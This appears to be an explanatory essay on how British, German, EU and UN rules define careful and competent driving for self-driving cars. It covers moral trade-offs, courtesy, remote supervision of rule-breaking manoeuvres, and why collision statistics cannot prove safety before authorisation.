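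The ban does not settle whether a car may swerve towards one person to save five, because the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic. It is also unclear whether a planner may include frailty in its estimate of harm. Frailty is a measure of vulnerability, but it overlaps with age, so the planner would arguably be weighing people by age. The safer reading is that a car may treat a pedestrian as more vulnerable than someone in a car, but may not compare two pedestrians by how frail they look. In everyday driving, where it does not have to choose between lives, it can still give both pedestrians more room.

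### Courtesy, mercy and good reasons

British criminal law already defines careless driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver. Driving "without reasonable consideration" for others is a separate way of committing the same offence, which suggests that a driver can be careful without being considerate. For example, someone can drive through a puddle and splash a pedestrian without putting anybody in danger.

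Britain's draft adds some courtesy to the standard. Principle 7 includes being considerate to children, older people and others at greater risk, and principle 1 brings in the Highway Code, which contains advice as well as law. That advice includes being patient, remembering that anyone can make a mistake, and holding back if someone pulls out in front of you. A car that followed it would show a modest kind of mercy by making allowances for people in the wrong.

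The standard of care and competence does not require generosity. A driver who lets a queue-jumper merge, or waits for a stranger to finish unloading a wheelchair, may be doing more than the standard requires. It would be hard to refuse a car authorisation for not doing the same. But the duties of predictability and reasonable traffic flow cover some of this behaviour, since drivers who never let anyone in make merging harder for everybody.

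The legal requirements are harder to meet when there is a good reason to break a rule. A competent and careful person would eventually cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, but the UN texts and principle 1 both require compliance with traffic law. Some traffic laws include an exception for such cases. In Britain, for example, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. Where there is no such exception, a car may be unable to both behave like a careful person and obey every rule.

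Under German law, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, and send the data the supervisor needs to decide. A car stuck behind the van would propose crossing the line and wait for approval. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse one that would endanger people. In Austin, Waymo's remote agent gave the car one wrong fact, and it drove past the bus. Because the German procedure requires both the supervisor and the car to assess the manoeuvre, a single mistake is less likely to lead to a dangerous one. The procedure still requires a supervisor to be free whenever a car gets stuck.

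### Whether results can prove competence

Respondents to Britain's consultations suggested a numerical standard, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers do. The Department decided against one. Small pilots cannot produce enough data, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to authorise a vehicle before it has been widely used on the roads.

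A rough calculation supports the first reason. Waymo's benchmark implies that average human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If British roads were similar, a pilot of 20 cars driving 40,000 miles each in a year would have about three injury crashes on average. If the cars were only as safe as average drivers, the pilot would have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the year without any. A year without an injury crash would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than average drivers, and weaker evidence that they were as safe as careful ones.

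The Department therefore relies on behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing driving systems with drivers good enough to train as examiners. Members of the public in workshops for the Department also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, and some found "careful and competent" ambiguous without more explanation.

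A self-driving car needs a much more varied driving test than a human learner does. A human's test can be short because an examiner can infer a lot from it. Someone who waits properly for a pedestrian with a walking stick will probably also wait for one with crutches. Software that waits for the first pedestrian may have learned to recognise only the stick. This is the facsimile problem, which Haas and colleagues described for language models.

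The Act requires the government to check behaviour before authorisation and to report every year on how the authorised fleet performs. Both checks are useful because injury figures miss violations that hurt nobody, and tests can miss a fault that appears once in ten million miles. Officials are also still working out how to assess the UN version of the standard, which is on GlobalAutoRegs' agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

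### The claim closest to the law

None of these rules treats the car as a moral agent. They impose duties on manufacturers, operators and supervisors, and the recorder exists so that people can be held to account. The choice is between the other two claims.

The wording of the British Act closely matches the design-only claim, under which a car need only be safe and lawful. But the draft principles define safety so broadly that the car must respond to context, anticipate what people expect and show consideration to those at risk. A car that did all this would have working counterparts of several moral abilities, as the functional claim requires.

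The two claims differ mainly over cases that no engineer foresaw, and in those cases the law supports the design-only claim. European rules require a driving system to handle situations that are *reasonably foreseeable*. For other situations, principle 9 calls for a strategy when a car risks exceeding its limits, and German law requires a car to stop and ask a person if it can't continue lawfully. No rule requires the car to work out for itself which considerations matter in such a situation. But a car can follow these rules only if it recognises that it has reached its limits and finds a place to stop that doesn't endanger anyone, so even this fallback depends on some judgement in the car.
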